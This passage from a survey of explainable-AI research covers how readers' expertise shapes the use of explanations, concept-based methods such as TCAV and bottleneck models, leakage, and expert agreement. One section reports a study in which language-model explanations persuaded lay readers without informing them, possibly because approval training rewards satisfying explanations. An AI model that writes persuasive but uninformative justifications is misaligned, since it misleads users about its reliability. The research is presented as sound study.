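The explanations had also changed. In 2024 the system displayed every sign it had detected, including those with low confidence, and in 2025 it displayed only the sign with the highest confidence. Perhaps skilled readers gained more in 2024 because they could tell which doubtful signs to ignore. If so, a designer can reduce the need for expertise by showing fewer signs. Giving both versions to the same dermatologists would test this.

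Experience did change how the dermatologists looked at the images. Eye tracking showed that the eyes of more experienced dermatologists paused less often, both with and without explanations. Dermatologists at all levels of experience paused more often when they disagreed with the classifier. Without explanations, they paused about 20 times per image when they disagreed and 14 when they agreed. With explanations, they paused about 23 and 17 times, so the explanations did not reduce how much they looked. All 76 readers were dermatologists, however, so the absence of a link with experience among them does not show how a patient would have done.

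### What a reader without task knowledge can learn

Comparing people by profession or years of practice always mixes differences in knowledge with other differences. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, instead removed the knowledge from the task. They began with a theoretical argument that separates three things a person might understand: the right answer for a case, the answer the model will give, and whether the model is wrong.

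An explanation that a program derives from the model alone can help anyone understand the model's answer. But if the person has already seen that answer, the explanation can't by itself help them judge whether it is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove this from a causal diagram and illustrate it with an alien who knows no human language. A model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with that category, but it doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't tell whether the article is about sport.

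This complements Guo and colleagues' proof that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation. The alien learns nothing about the model's errors because it has nothing to compare the explanation with. If both results are right, explanations can improve decisions only for readers who have relevant knowledge but would not have used it without help.

Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two ways such knowledge can expose an error. A reader may know that a feature is irrelevant or shouldn't count, such as race in a prediction of reoffending. Or the reader may know that a feature points the opposite way from how the model uses it. If education tends to go with less reoffending, a model that predicts reoffending because of someone's education is suspect.

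Knowledge of this kind can also mislead. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was an important clue to whether a review was fake. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention specific places. Common sense would lead most people to dismiss the word, but they could learn something about fake reviews by asking why it mattered.

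In the experiment, 242 participants judged from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of eight profiles, they saw a model's prediction and which of the two features had influenced it more. One group saw the real names of the features, and the other saw only "feature A" and "feature B". Participants agreed with the model 54.32% of the time when they saw the real names and 70.64% of the time when they didn't.

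This may not show over-reliance among people who don't understand the explanation. The researchers invented the model and the profiles, so there were no true incomes and no answer could be right or wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues also say that following the model is the sensible choice for someone with nothing else to go on.

The size of the gap also depends on the design. Half of the predictions went against what most people would expect, for instance by giving a high income to someone with little education. The people who could see the names had a reason to reject those, and they did. Among the 70 who held the expected views about age and education, agreement looked like this:

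| Model's prediction | Explanation highlights education | Explanation highlights age |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the reader's expectation | 90.71% | 83.57% |
| Contradicts it | 22.14% | 25.00% |

These readers mostly compared the prediction with their own guess. Changing the explanation moved agreement by only 7 points when the prediction matched their expectations, and by 3 when it didn't. If all eight predictions had matched, hiding the feature names would probably have *lowered* agreement. The experiment shows that readers who know what the features mean use that knowledge, but in this task they used it mainly to form their own answer.

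### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, varied the task instead of the reader. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, a subject people feel they know something about. In the other, 561 people predicted what type of forest covered a piece of land, a subject people feel they know much less about. Wang and Yin tested whether four common kinds of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it when it was right and not when it was wrong.

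The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. In the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations did none of these three things. In the familiar one, showing how much each feature contributed did more of them. We would expect this from the argument about the alien. But predicting reoffending and predicting forest cover differ in much more than familiarity, and people who feel knowledgeable about crime may not be able to predict it. The comparison therefore supports the theory but doesn't establish that familiarity caused the difference.

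A smaller study gives a better view of what people do with their knowledge. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes and worked out people's occupations from short biographies. When participants overrode the AI, they did so in one of three ways:

- They had a strong view of the right answer and the AI contradicted it.
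- The explanation relied on a feature that they thought should not matter, or not in that way.
- They believed that this was the sort of case on which an AI is unreliable.

Although feature weights should support the second route, they did not improve these participants' decisions and led them to accept more wrong answers. Showing two similar past cases, each with the AI's answer and the correct one, worked better, and people who used them made better decisions than either they or the AI made alone. Similar cases interfered less with people forming their own view, and helped people who had no view to form one. Anyone could also recognize an AI error on a similar case as a warning.

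That makes similar cases attractive for readers with little task expertise, but the study's participants were poorly suited to testing this. Nearly three-quarters had often used machine-learning tools or called themselves experts in them. Their background made no significant difference to the results, but this is weak evidence because there were only 26 participants and their backgrounds were so similar. Chen, Liao and colleagues also cite a finding from child welfare, consistent with the general pattern, that less experienced caseworkers follow an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones do more of their own screening.

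### Training in AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) who knew nothing of programming or AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons in chatty English, another just announced its moves, as in "I will move right", and the third printed a row of unlabelled numbers.

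Each number was the program's estimate of the future reward from a possible move, and the program always picked the move with the highest number. A student who knew this could predict the next move. But the numbers didn't show why one move was better than another, and the program didn't store that information.

The robot that gave reasons tended to rank highest in both groups, but the groups disagreed more about the other two. The AI students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the numbers robot, but rated the numbers robot as more intelligent. The crowd workers had no preference among the three robots on intelligence, and preferred the announcing robot to the numbers robot on every other measure. Overall, the AI students had about twice the crowd workers' odds of ranking the numbers robot highly.

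The students saw the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and as something they could use for debugging, though many admitted they couldn't interpret them. A small minority worked out what the numbers were. Some crowd workers concluded that the output must come from something clever because they couldn't understand it. Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, and found it in both groups but more strongly among the students.

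The students were partly right, because the numbers did come from the robot's decision process and were the only display of the three that showed any of it. The chatty reasons came from a separate language program, which the researchers had built to produce what a person might say while making the same moves. In the terms used earlier, the reasons were plausible and the numbers were closer to faithful. But the students overestimated how much they could do with the numbers. Lay users are less likely to make that mistake, because they don't expect to repair the robot.

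Participants gave their impressions of the robots but made no decisions with their help, so it's unclear whether the students' faith in numbers would have led them to worse decisions. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to study AI. The two groups were similar in age and education, but students on a demanding course may differ from crowd workers in other ways.

Training in AI does seem to help with numbers that have a clear meaning. Ehsan and colleagues mention an ethnographic study of a company where business analysts read an AI system's accuracy score as an overall grade, good or bad, while data scientists wanted to know whether the errors were false alarms or misses. An auditor should ask the same question about the classifier in the clinic, and an auditor without AI training would need an explanation that raised it.

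### Do differences between lay users matter?

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) doubt that age, personality or a little experience with AI changes what readers get from an explanation, even if expertise does. They also doubt that designers should fit explanations to each person. They gave 149 lay users a program that labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic and highlighted the ten words that mattered most for each label, with weights calculated by LIME. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could, then answered 12 questions about how the system worked.

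Gender and previous experience with AI had no detectable relation to how well people understood the system, how much they trusted it or how much they used the explanations. Of the five personality traits, only openness to new ideas was related to the test score, and more open people scored lower. Older people also scored lower, but by only about 0.6 points out of 15 for every ten years of age. Age and personality together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

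This is good evidence against elaborate personalisation for lay users, but not against the effects of expertise, because hardly any participants had expertise. They rated their experience with AI from 0 to 10, and 95% of the answers fell between 1 and 4. Within that range, the margins of error are consistent with more experienced people scoring perhaps one point higher out of 15, but not much more. We can't tell from the study how an engineer would have done. It also included no domain experts, such as professional moderators, and tested only one form of explanation.

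People's ratings of how well they understood the system had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014). Trust was slightly higher among people who felt they understood the system, but not among those who actually did. So asking readers whether they understood an explanation is a poor way to measure their understanding.

That helps resolve an apparent conflict with *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), in which lay people rated six styles of explanation in written scenarios about loans, medical diagnoses, self-driving cars and film recommendations. One style listed every factor behind a decision. Others compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, or with their own past self. No style was best for everyone, and which one people valued depended on who they were and on the situation. This study asked for opinions,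 whereas Nimmo and colleagues tested understanding, and the two can differ. A designer who gives each lay user the style they like best may well please them more without improving their understanding.

### Readers who cannot check the answer

Lay users are often in a worse position than the alien, because the explanation is in a language they speak and seems to make sense. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set out to study people who can follow an explanation but can't verify the answer. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

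Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace instead, which is closer to what most commercial systems display. The other two groups saw an explanation written after the model had answered. For one group, it gave only arguments that the answer was right, and for the other, it gave arguments for and against the answer.

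| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The middle column of figures shows over-reliance, as defined earlier. It was highest with the one-sided argument and lowest with arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues give more prominence to the last column, which they call false trust. The group that saw no explanation had the worst result on that measure.

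The two columns give different results because false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. With no explanation, people accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones, so false trust was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. The one-sided argument raised both acceptance rates, but raised the rate for right answers much more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what people accepted. The middle column is useful for someone worried about each wrong answer that gets accepted, and the last column for someone deciding how far to rely on an accepted answer.

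Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. The figures partly support this for the one-sided argument but not for the trace. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. The paper also describes arguments for and against as the only format that improved people's judgments of both right and wrong answers, but the summary also improved both, by a smaller amount.

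All of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points, and the gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations is 11. The true margin of error is probably wider, because the 100 judgements came from only 25 people, and someone who accepts one wrong answer may be inclined to accept others. The increase in accepted right answers, about 14 points for the trace and the one-sided argument, comes closest to a firm result. The two-sided format looks promising and deserves a larger trial.

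Whatever the format, these readers were correct only 54% to 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Under the payoffs in the earlier example, where accepting a wrong answer loses twice what accepting a right one gains, every group would have done better to reject every answer.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, with 83.0% of ratings positive, and the reasoning trace scored lowest, with 56.5%. Yet the one-sided argument could not have been a record of how the AI reached its answer, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after DeepSeek R1 had produced the answer. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models good at writing explanations that satisfy people. Readers correctly judged whether the answer was right 66.7% of the time when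 they found a trace unhelpful, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. Traces that made no sense to readers seem to have made them more cautious, often with good reason.

Even within this group, the explanation that worked best may have depended on how well readers knew the subject. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they might work it out judged 47.4% of answers correctly with no explanation and 64.0% with arguments for and against. Those who said they already knew the solution did worse with the arguments, judging 61.5% correctly compared with 80.0% with no explanation. Perhaps some of them doubted what they knew after reading a fluent case against a right answer. These subgroups are small and people sorted themselves into them, so the reversal may be a fluke. If it holds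 up, giving arguments for and against could harm readers who can check the answer, even though it best protects those who can't.

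## Concepts taken from a field's experts

A dermatologist is better able to check an explanation in dermatologists' own terms, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiments. But a network trained on photographs has nothing inside it labelled "atypical pigment network". Engineers have two main ways to connect such a term to the network's numbers. They can search a trained network for a pattern of activity that matches the term, or they can build a network that has to work out which terms apply to an image before it gives an answer.

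### Searching a finished network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version of the search testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For the clinic's classifier it would go like this:

1. A dermatologist collects photographs that show an atypical pigment network, and an engineer adds a set of random photographs.
2. The engineer runs both sets through the classifier and records the activity in one layer. Each photograph becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions.
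3. A simple program fits a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The *concept activation vector*, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each photograph of a melanoma, the engineer calculates how the "melanoma" score would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in the direction of *v*.
5. The TCAV score is the share of those photographs for which the change is positive.

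The calculation in step 4 is a directional derivative. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's activity for photograph *x*, and *h* turns that activity into the melanoma score, then

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers. The melanoma score rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the first and falls by 0.2 for each unit added to the second, and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Then *S* = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so this photograph counts as positive. If 170 of 200 melanoma photographs are positive, the TCAV score is 0.85. The score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a positive photograph counts the same whether the concept matters a little or a lot.

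Even a set of photographs with nothing in common will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where they could work out the right answer. They printed captions on pictures, trained networks on them, and then measured how well each network did without the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture. Fifty crowd workers who saw saliency maps instead correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

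The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the model did often grade mild cases too severely. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight. TCAV can reveal a fault like this but can't correct it. It also describes a whole class of images, so it suits an engineer or auditor better than a patient asking about a single image.

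The vector computed for a concept depends on who supplied the examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two collections of labelled images. Each vector recognised its concept fairly well, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

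Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar shifts with other concept-based methods. When they used one collection of labelled images, the explanation for a network's output of "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, but it changed to plaything and road when they used the other collection with the same network. The researchers recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training images, but few such collections exist.

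### Building the concepts in

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the other approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concept scores from the image. Another part predicts the label from those scores alone, so a user can change a score and see what happens to the label.

In an invented example, a melanoma model uses three concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The model multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 2.5 to get a total *z*. The probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and the model outputs "melanoma" when this probability exceeds 50%.

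| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Irregular streaks | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue-white veil | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total minus 2.5 | | | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 69% | 40% |

A blue-white veil is a hazy bluish area over part of a lesion. In this example, the dermatologist sees that the blue is ink from a skin marker and sets the model's score for the veil to 0, which changes the output from "melanoma" to "harmless mole". With an ordinary classifier, the dermatologist could have disagreed with the answer but would have had no such score to correct.

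Koh and colleagues tested such models on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was identifying a bird as one of 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Their best bottleneck model identified the right species 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network, and did slightly better than the ordinary network in grading the X-rays. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical grading error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

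A program, not a radiologist, made those corrections by replacing the model's scores with the values recorded in the data, so the experiment shows what perfect corrections could achieve.

The effect of corrections also depends on how engineers train the two parts. In *independent* training, the part that predicts the label learns from the true concept values. In *joint* training, both parts learn together, and the engineers choose how heavily to penalise concept errors relative to label errors. Independent models gained more from corrections, but on the knees they did slightly worse without them. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in a joint model of the knees, replacing all its scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse, because the scores no longer meant quite what their names suggested.

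### Who chose the words

Both methods need somebody to make the list. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *SkinCon*, present 3,886 photographs of skin conditions with labels such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". Two dermatologists, with five and six years of clinical experience, chose 48 terms from their profession's standard vocabulary before looking at the images. A single dermatologist then labelled every image. (For the melanoma signs in Chanda and colleagues' work, a panel of dermatologists approved a list drawn from the literature, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*.)

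Dermatologists use the SkinCon terms to help a colleague picture a lesion, as in "erythematous plaques with scale". Some terms depend on facts a photograph may not show. A flat spot is a "macule" if it is under a centimetre across and a "patch" if larger, and Daneshjou and colleagues admit that judging size from an image is subjective.

The list then shrank because the method needed about 50 images to recognise a concept reliably, and only 22 of the 48 concepts had that many in the larger part of the collection. "Blue" and "grey" were dropped because they had only five images each there, even though dermatologists look for blue-grey colour when they assess a possible melanoma. An explanation limited to the remaining 22 terms can't mention blue, and a dermatologist who doesn't know how the list was made might take the omission to mean that the lesion isn't blue.

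Experts' terms can at least make a fault easier to find. In a bottleneck model that Daneshjou and colleagues built with the 22 concepts, ulcers counted towards cancer, as a dermatologist would expect, but scars counted against it. That is risky because recurrent skin cancers often appear near the scar from an earlier operation. The images probably included few such cases.

But explanations in experts' terms can also hide poor performance. The same model uses the same terms for every patient, yet on the darkest skin tones it scored a malignant lesion higher than a harmless one only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A patient could not learn this from an explanation of a single case, so an auditor would have to check the results by skin tone.

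### How far experts agree

If dermatologists apply a term differently, a model trained on one dermatologist's labels will reproduce that person's usage. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, had five observers look for melanoma signs in the same 200 images. They measured agreement with kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

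which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

| Sign | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 |
| Asymmetry of structure | 0.49 |
| Streaks | 0.45 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 |

The three signs in the worked example score between 0.35 and 0.45, which counts as fair to moderate. So when a dermatologist changes the model's score for a blue-white veil, the model may have made a mistake, or the dermatologist may use the term differently from the person who labelled the data.

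Asymmetry, which is also on the patient's ABCDE checklist, did a little better than the atypical pigment network, so a more technical term is not necessarily more reliable. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues suggest that simple diagnostic rules for non-experts should use only signs that most dermatologists can identify easily.

Two of the five observers had less than five years' experience of skin microscopy, which may have lowered the figures. *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, a study of a newer skin-imaging technique, found that experienced readers agreed with each other more than novices did on all ten signs. But even the experienced readers' agreement was only 0.49 on severe dysplasia, a sign of abnormal cell growth.

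Independent dermatologists agreed with SkinCon's labels 94% of the time, but this is little evidence that the labels are more reliable if the figure counts every yes-or-no decision about whether a term applies to an image. Most of the 48 terms are absent from any one image. A sample of 323 images had 1,082 labels, or about 3.4 per image, so someone who marked every term as absent would match about 93% of the decisions.

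Kappa has the opposite weakness, in that it can be low despite high agreement when a sign is almost always present or almost always absent. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* reports a feature of mouth tissue on which pathologists agreed completely in 91% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.33. Another measure, less sensitive to how common a feature is, gave 0.94. Testing agreement on SkinCon's rarer terms would require images chosen so that each term appears in a good share of them.

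### What else a score can carry

Suppose the melanoma model has no concept for bleeding. During training, it might learn to give bleeding moles a high score for "blue-white veil", whether or not they have one, because this makes its diagnoses more accurate. A dermatologist who sees no veil sets the score to 0. The new score is correct about the veil, but the change removes the only trace of the bleeding, so the output changes to "harmless mole".

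Researchers call this *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment using only concepts from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode evidence of spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

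They define leakage using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If *c* is the true value of a concept, *ĉ* the model's score for it and *y* the label, then the score leaks information about the label when

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*).

A score can also leak information about other concepts. Fractional scores make both kinds of leakage easier. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.84 both mean "veil present" to a dermatologist, but the rest of the model can treat them as different signals.

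*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows this with artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the label. A bottleneck model with fractional scores still predicted the label accurately. When the scores were forced to yes or no, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

The bird data, the standard test for bottleneck models, have a worse problem. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, to remove annotators' errors. So a model that recognises a crow can predict "black wings" without using any information from the wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-wide labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They then trained classifiers only on the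 labels for individual photographs. The best classifier named the right species in 37.5% of cases, whereas widely used bottleneck models do so in more than 70%.

A model could legitimately exceed 37.5%, because one crowd worker labelled each photograph, with some mistakes, and a yes-or-no label loses detail that a model could use. But much of the extra accuracy disappeared when Saralajew and colleagues made a model compute each concept score from a small patch of the photograph. The accuracy that its scores could support fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, a model trained on the species-wide labels used the bird's head as evidence for concepts about its wings and tail.

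Ramaswamy and colleagues found another sign that models may not reason from concepts to labels. They measured how easily a network could learn each concept, with higher scores meaning easier. In one comparison, "bathroom" scored 43, "toilet" 40, "shower" 19 and "bathtub" 11. If a network can learn to recognise a bathroom more easily than any of the things in it, the explanation "bathroom, because there is a bathtub" probably reverses what happened. Some of the difficulty may come from labels that people apply inconsistently, which no network can reliably predict.

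*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales must either do badly or get the information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls some of this leakage benign, and argues that a model can keep it and still respond properly to corrections, as long as engineers train it to give the right answer when all its concepts are set to their true values.

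That is a good defence for someone who mainly wants accurate answers and useful corrections, but a weaker one for a reader who wants to know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's answers even without leakage. That conclusion seems hasty. If a model passes only yes-or-no concept values to its final step, it may make more mistakes, but a reader can see which values led to each one.

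Engineers can test for leakage in advance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's scores. If the second predicts the label better, the scores contain information beyond the concept values. But a low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts.

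### Whether concepts help people

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers to work out which of four scenes, such as a bedroom or a kitchen, a model had identified in a picture. Some workers got explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and they ticked the concepts they could find in the picture. The others saw example pictures for each scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Time per picture | Match with the model's output |
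|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that best matched what a person ticked was the model's output. This rate hardly changes with the number of concepts and is barely higher than with example pictures.

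The paper puts the limit at 32 concepts and describes longer explanations as much less useful. The experiment doesn't establish that, because nobody had to use more than 32. An explanation with 64 concepts appeared only in a question about preferences, and 6% of people chose it. People clearly took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts present, but their performance began to decline well before 32. Domain experts might manage longer lists of terms they use every day.

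In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections that Koh and colleagues had simulated. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten SkinCon photographs as melanoma or as a harmless growth. A bottleneck model that used the 22 concepts assisted them, and it diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly. Seven of the clinicians made a total of 93 changes to concept scores, but only 14 of those changed the model's diagnosis. The corrections often made the scores more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses.

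When clinicians changed a score, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they didn't. Furby and colleagues think making changes helped the clinicians trust the model about as much as it deserved. But clinicians may have changed scores mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would also explain the difference. Their own diagnoses were correct 78.3% of the time. All the clinicians saw the concepts, so we can't tell whether the concepts helped.

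In the same paper, 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Players who saw the concepts as well as the advice followed the advice more often (p = 0.036) and made better moves (p = 0.042) than those who saw only the advice. Players who changed the concepts agreed with the model more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.27).

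The gain from seeing the concepts is also uncertain. Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The groups did different tasks with different models, and only the card players had a comparison group without explanations, so these results do not show that experts who adjust concepts become more sceptical while lay people become more trusting. The concepts also differed greatly in how familiar they were. Anyone who knows the rules of Blackjack can check the total of a hand, but a patient may not know what "telangiectasia" (small visible blood vessels) means. The Blackjack study therefore gives no evidence about what lay users do with a domain expert's vocabulary.

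### Lists written by language models

Having specialists label thousands of images is expensive, so some researchers now use a language model to generate the concepts. A vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, can then score how well each concept fits an image.

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, use two models to diagnose skin lesions. A vision-language model scores terms from existing lists, some written by medical experts and some by language models. A threshold turns the scores into a list of signs, which a language model uses to make a diagnosis. The best combinations beat an ordinary bottleneck model by 1.5 to 8 percentage points on three sets of images, on a measure that gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles. The diagnoses improved further when the researchers replaced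 the predicted signs with the true ones.

Turning the scores into a plain list stops information from leaking through fractions. But one version of the method lets information in another way, by giving the language model a few earlier cases and their diagnoses in its instructions, chosen because their images look like the new one. The language model could copy the diagnosis of a similar-looking mole while the explanation still lists clinical signs. This version did better on two of the three sets of images, and it would be worth checking how much of the improvement came from copying.

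Automatically generated lists don't solve the older problems either. LF-CBM is a bottleneck model that takes its concepts from a language model and needs no concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that LF-CBM leaks strongly, because its final step picks up information about the label from fractional scores.

The resulting vocabulary probably still comes indirectly from dermatologists, because a language model asked for signs of melanoma will tend to repeat terms from the medical texts in its training data. But in SkinCon a dermatologist decided which photographs showed an ulcer, and other dermatologists could check those decisions. With an automatic list, the vision-language model determines what counts as an ulcer, based on the captions it learned from. A dermatologist who recognises every term may therefore assume that the terms have their usual meaning, even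 though nobody has checked this.

Before relying on such a list, a clinic could ask its dermatologists to remove terms they don't use and to label a sample of images for comparison. The dermatologists could also add signs that the language model left out, but only those they can put into words.

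## Concepts the model has and people lack

A mole classifier may also rely on patterns that no dermatologist has noticed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) draws human knowledge, *H*, and machine knowledge, *M*, as two overlapping circles. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, would include "atypical pigment network" if the classifier has learned to detect one. *H* − *M* is what only people know, such as how much a biopsy hurts. Patterns that only the classifier has learned belong to *M* − *H*.

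People can have a concept without having a word for it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers use "blue" for both, but they can see the difference.

Lacking a concept is also different from being unable to learn it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that matter to a model's computation and that nobody can translate into human terms. Any other concept in *M* − *H* moves into the overlap once somebody learns it.

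### What would show that one exists

A counting argument can make it seem inevitable that models have concepts people lack. Pierucci and colleagues treat any set of a network's possible internal states as a distinction the network could draw. *N* states form 2^*N* such sets, so even 100 states would allow about 10^30 distinctions. If the number of states is infinite, there are more distinctions than any language has finite descriptions.

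But nearly all of these sets are arbitrary, and the network makes no use of them. The same argument works for a thermometer, which has no concepts at all. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses a concept that people lack. They suggest looking for an internal structure with these properties:

- Researchers can find it again across many different inputs.
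- Changing it changes what the model does, in a repeatable way.
- Descriptions of it in human terms are poor or keep changing, although the structure itself is stable.

The last property is the hardest to interpret. A poor description may only mean that the method was poor, and a pattern that makes no sense may be a mixture of several ordinary concepts. A candidate would also stop counting as a machine-only concept as soon as somebody described it well. Repeated failures to describe a pattern could make it more likely that the concept is machine-only, but they could hardly prove that nobody will ever understand it.

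*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a rival conjecture called explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything that matters to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The paper does not argue for either form, and it restricts both to a class of intelligences that it leaves for later work to define.

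So far, researchers who look inside models have mostly found familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this is because the search usually starts from a human label, as it does in TCAV. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts are recoverable from a network trained without human games. Most of that work started from human labels too, but a method that used none also found patterns that people could interpret. The overlap between *M* and *H* therefore seems real, at least in chess, but these results are weak evidence of how much lies outside it.

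### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

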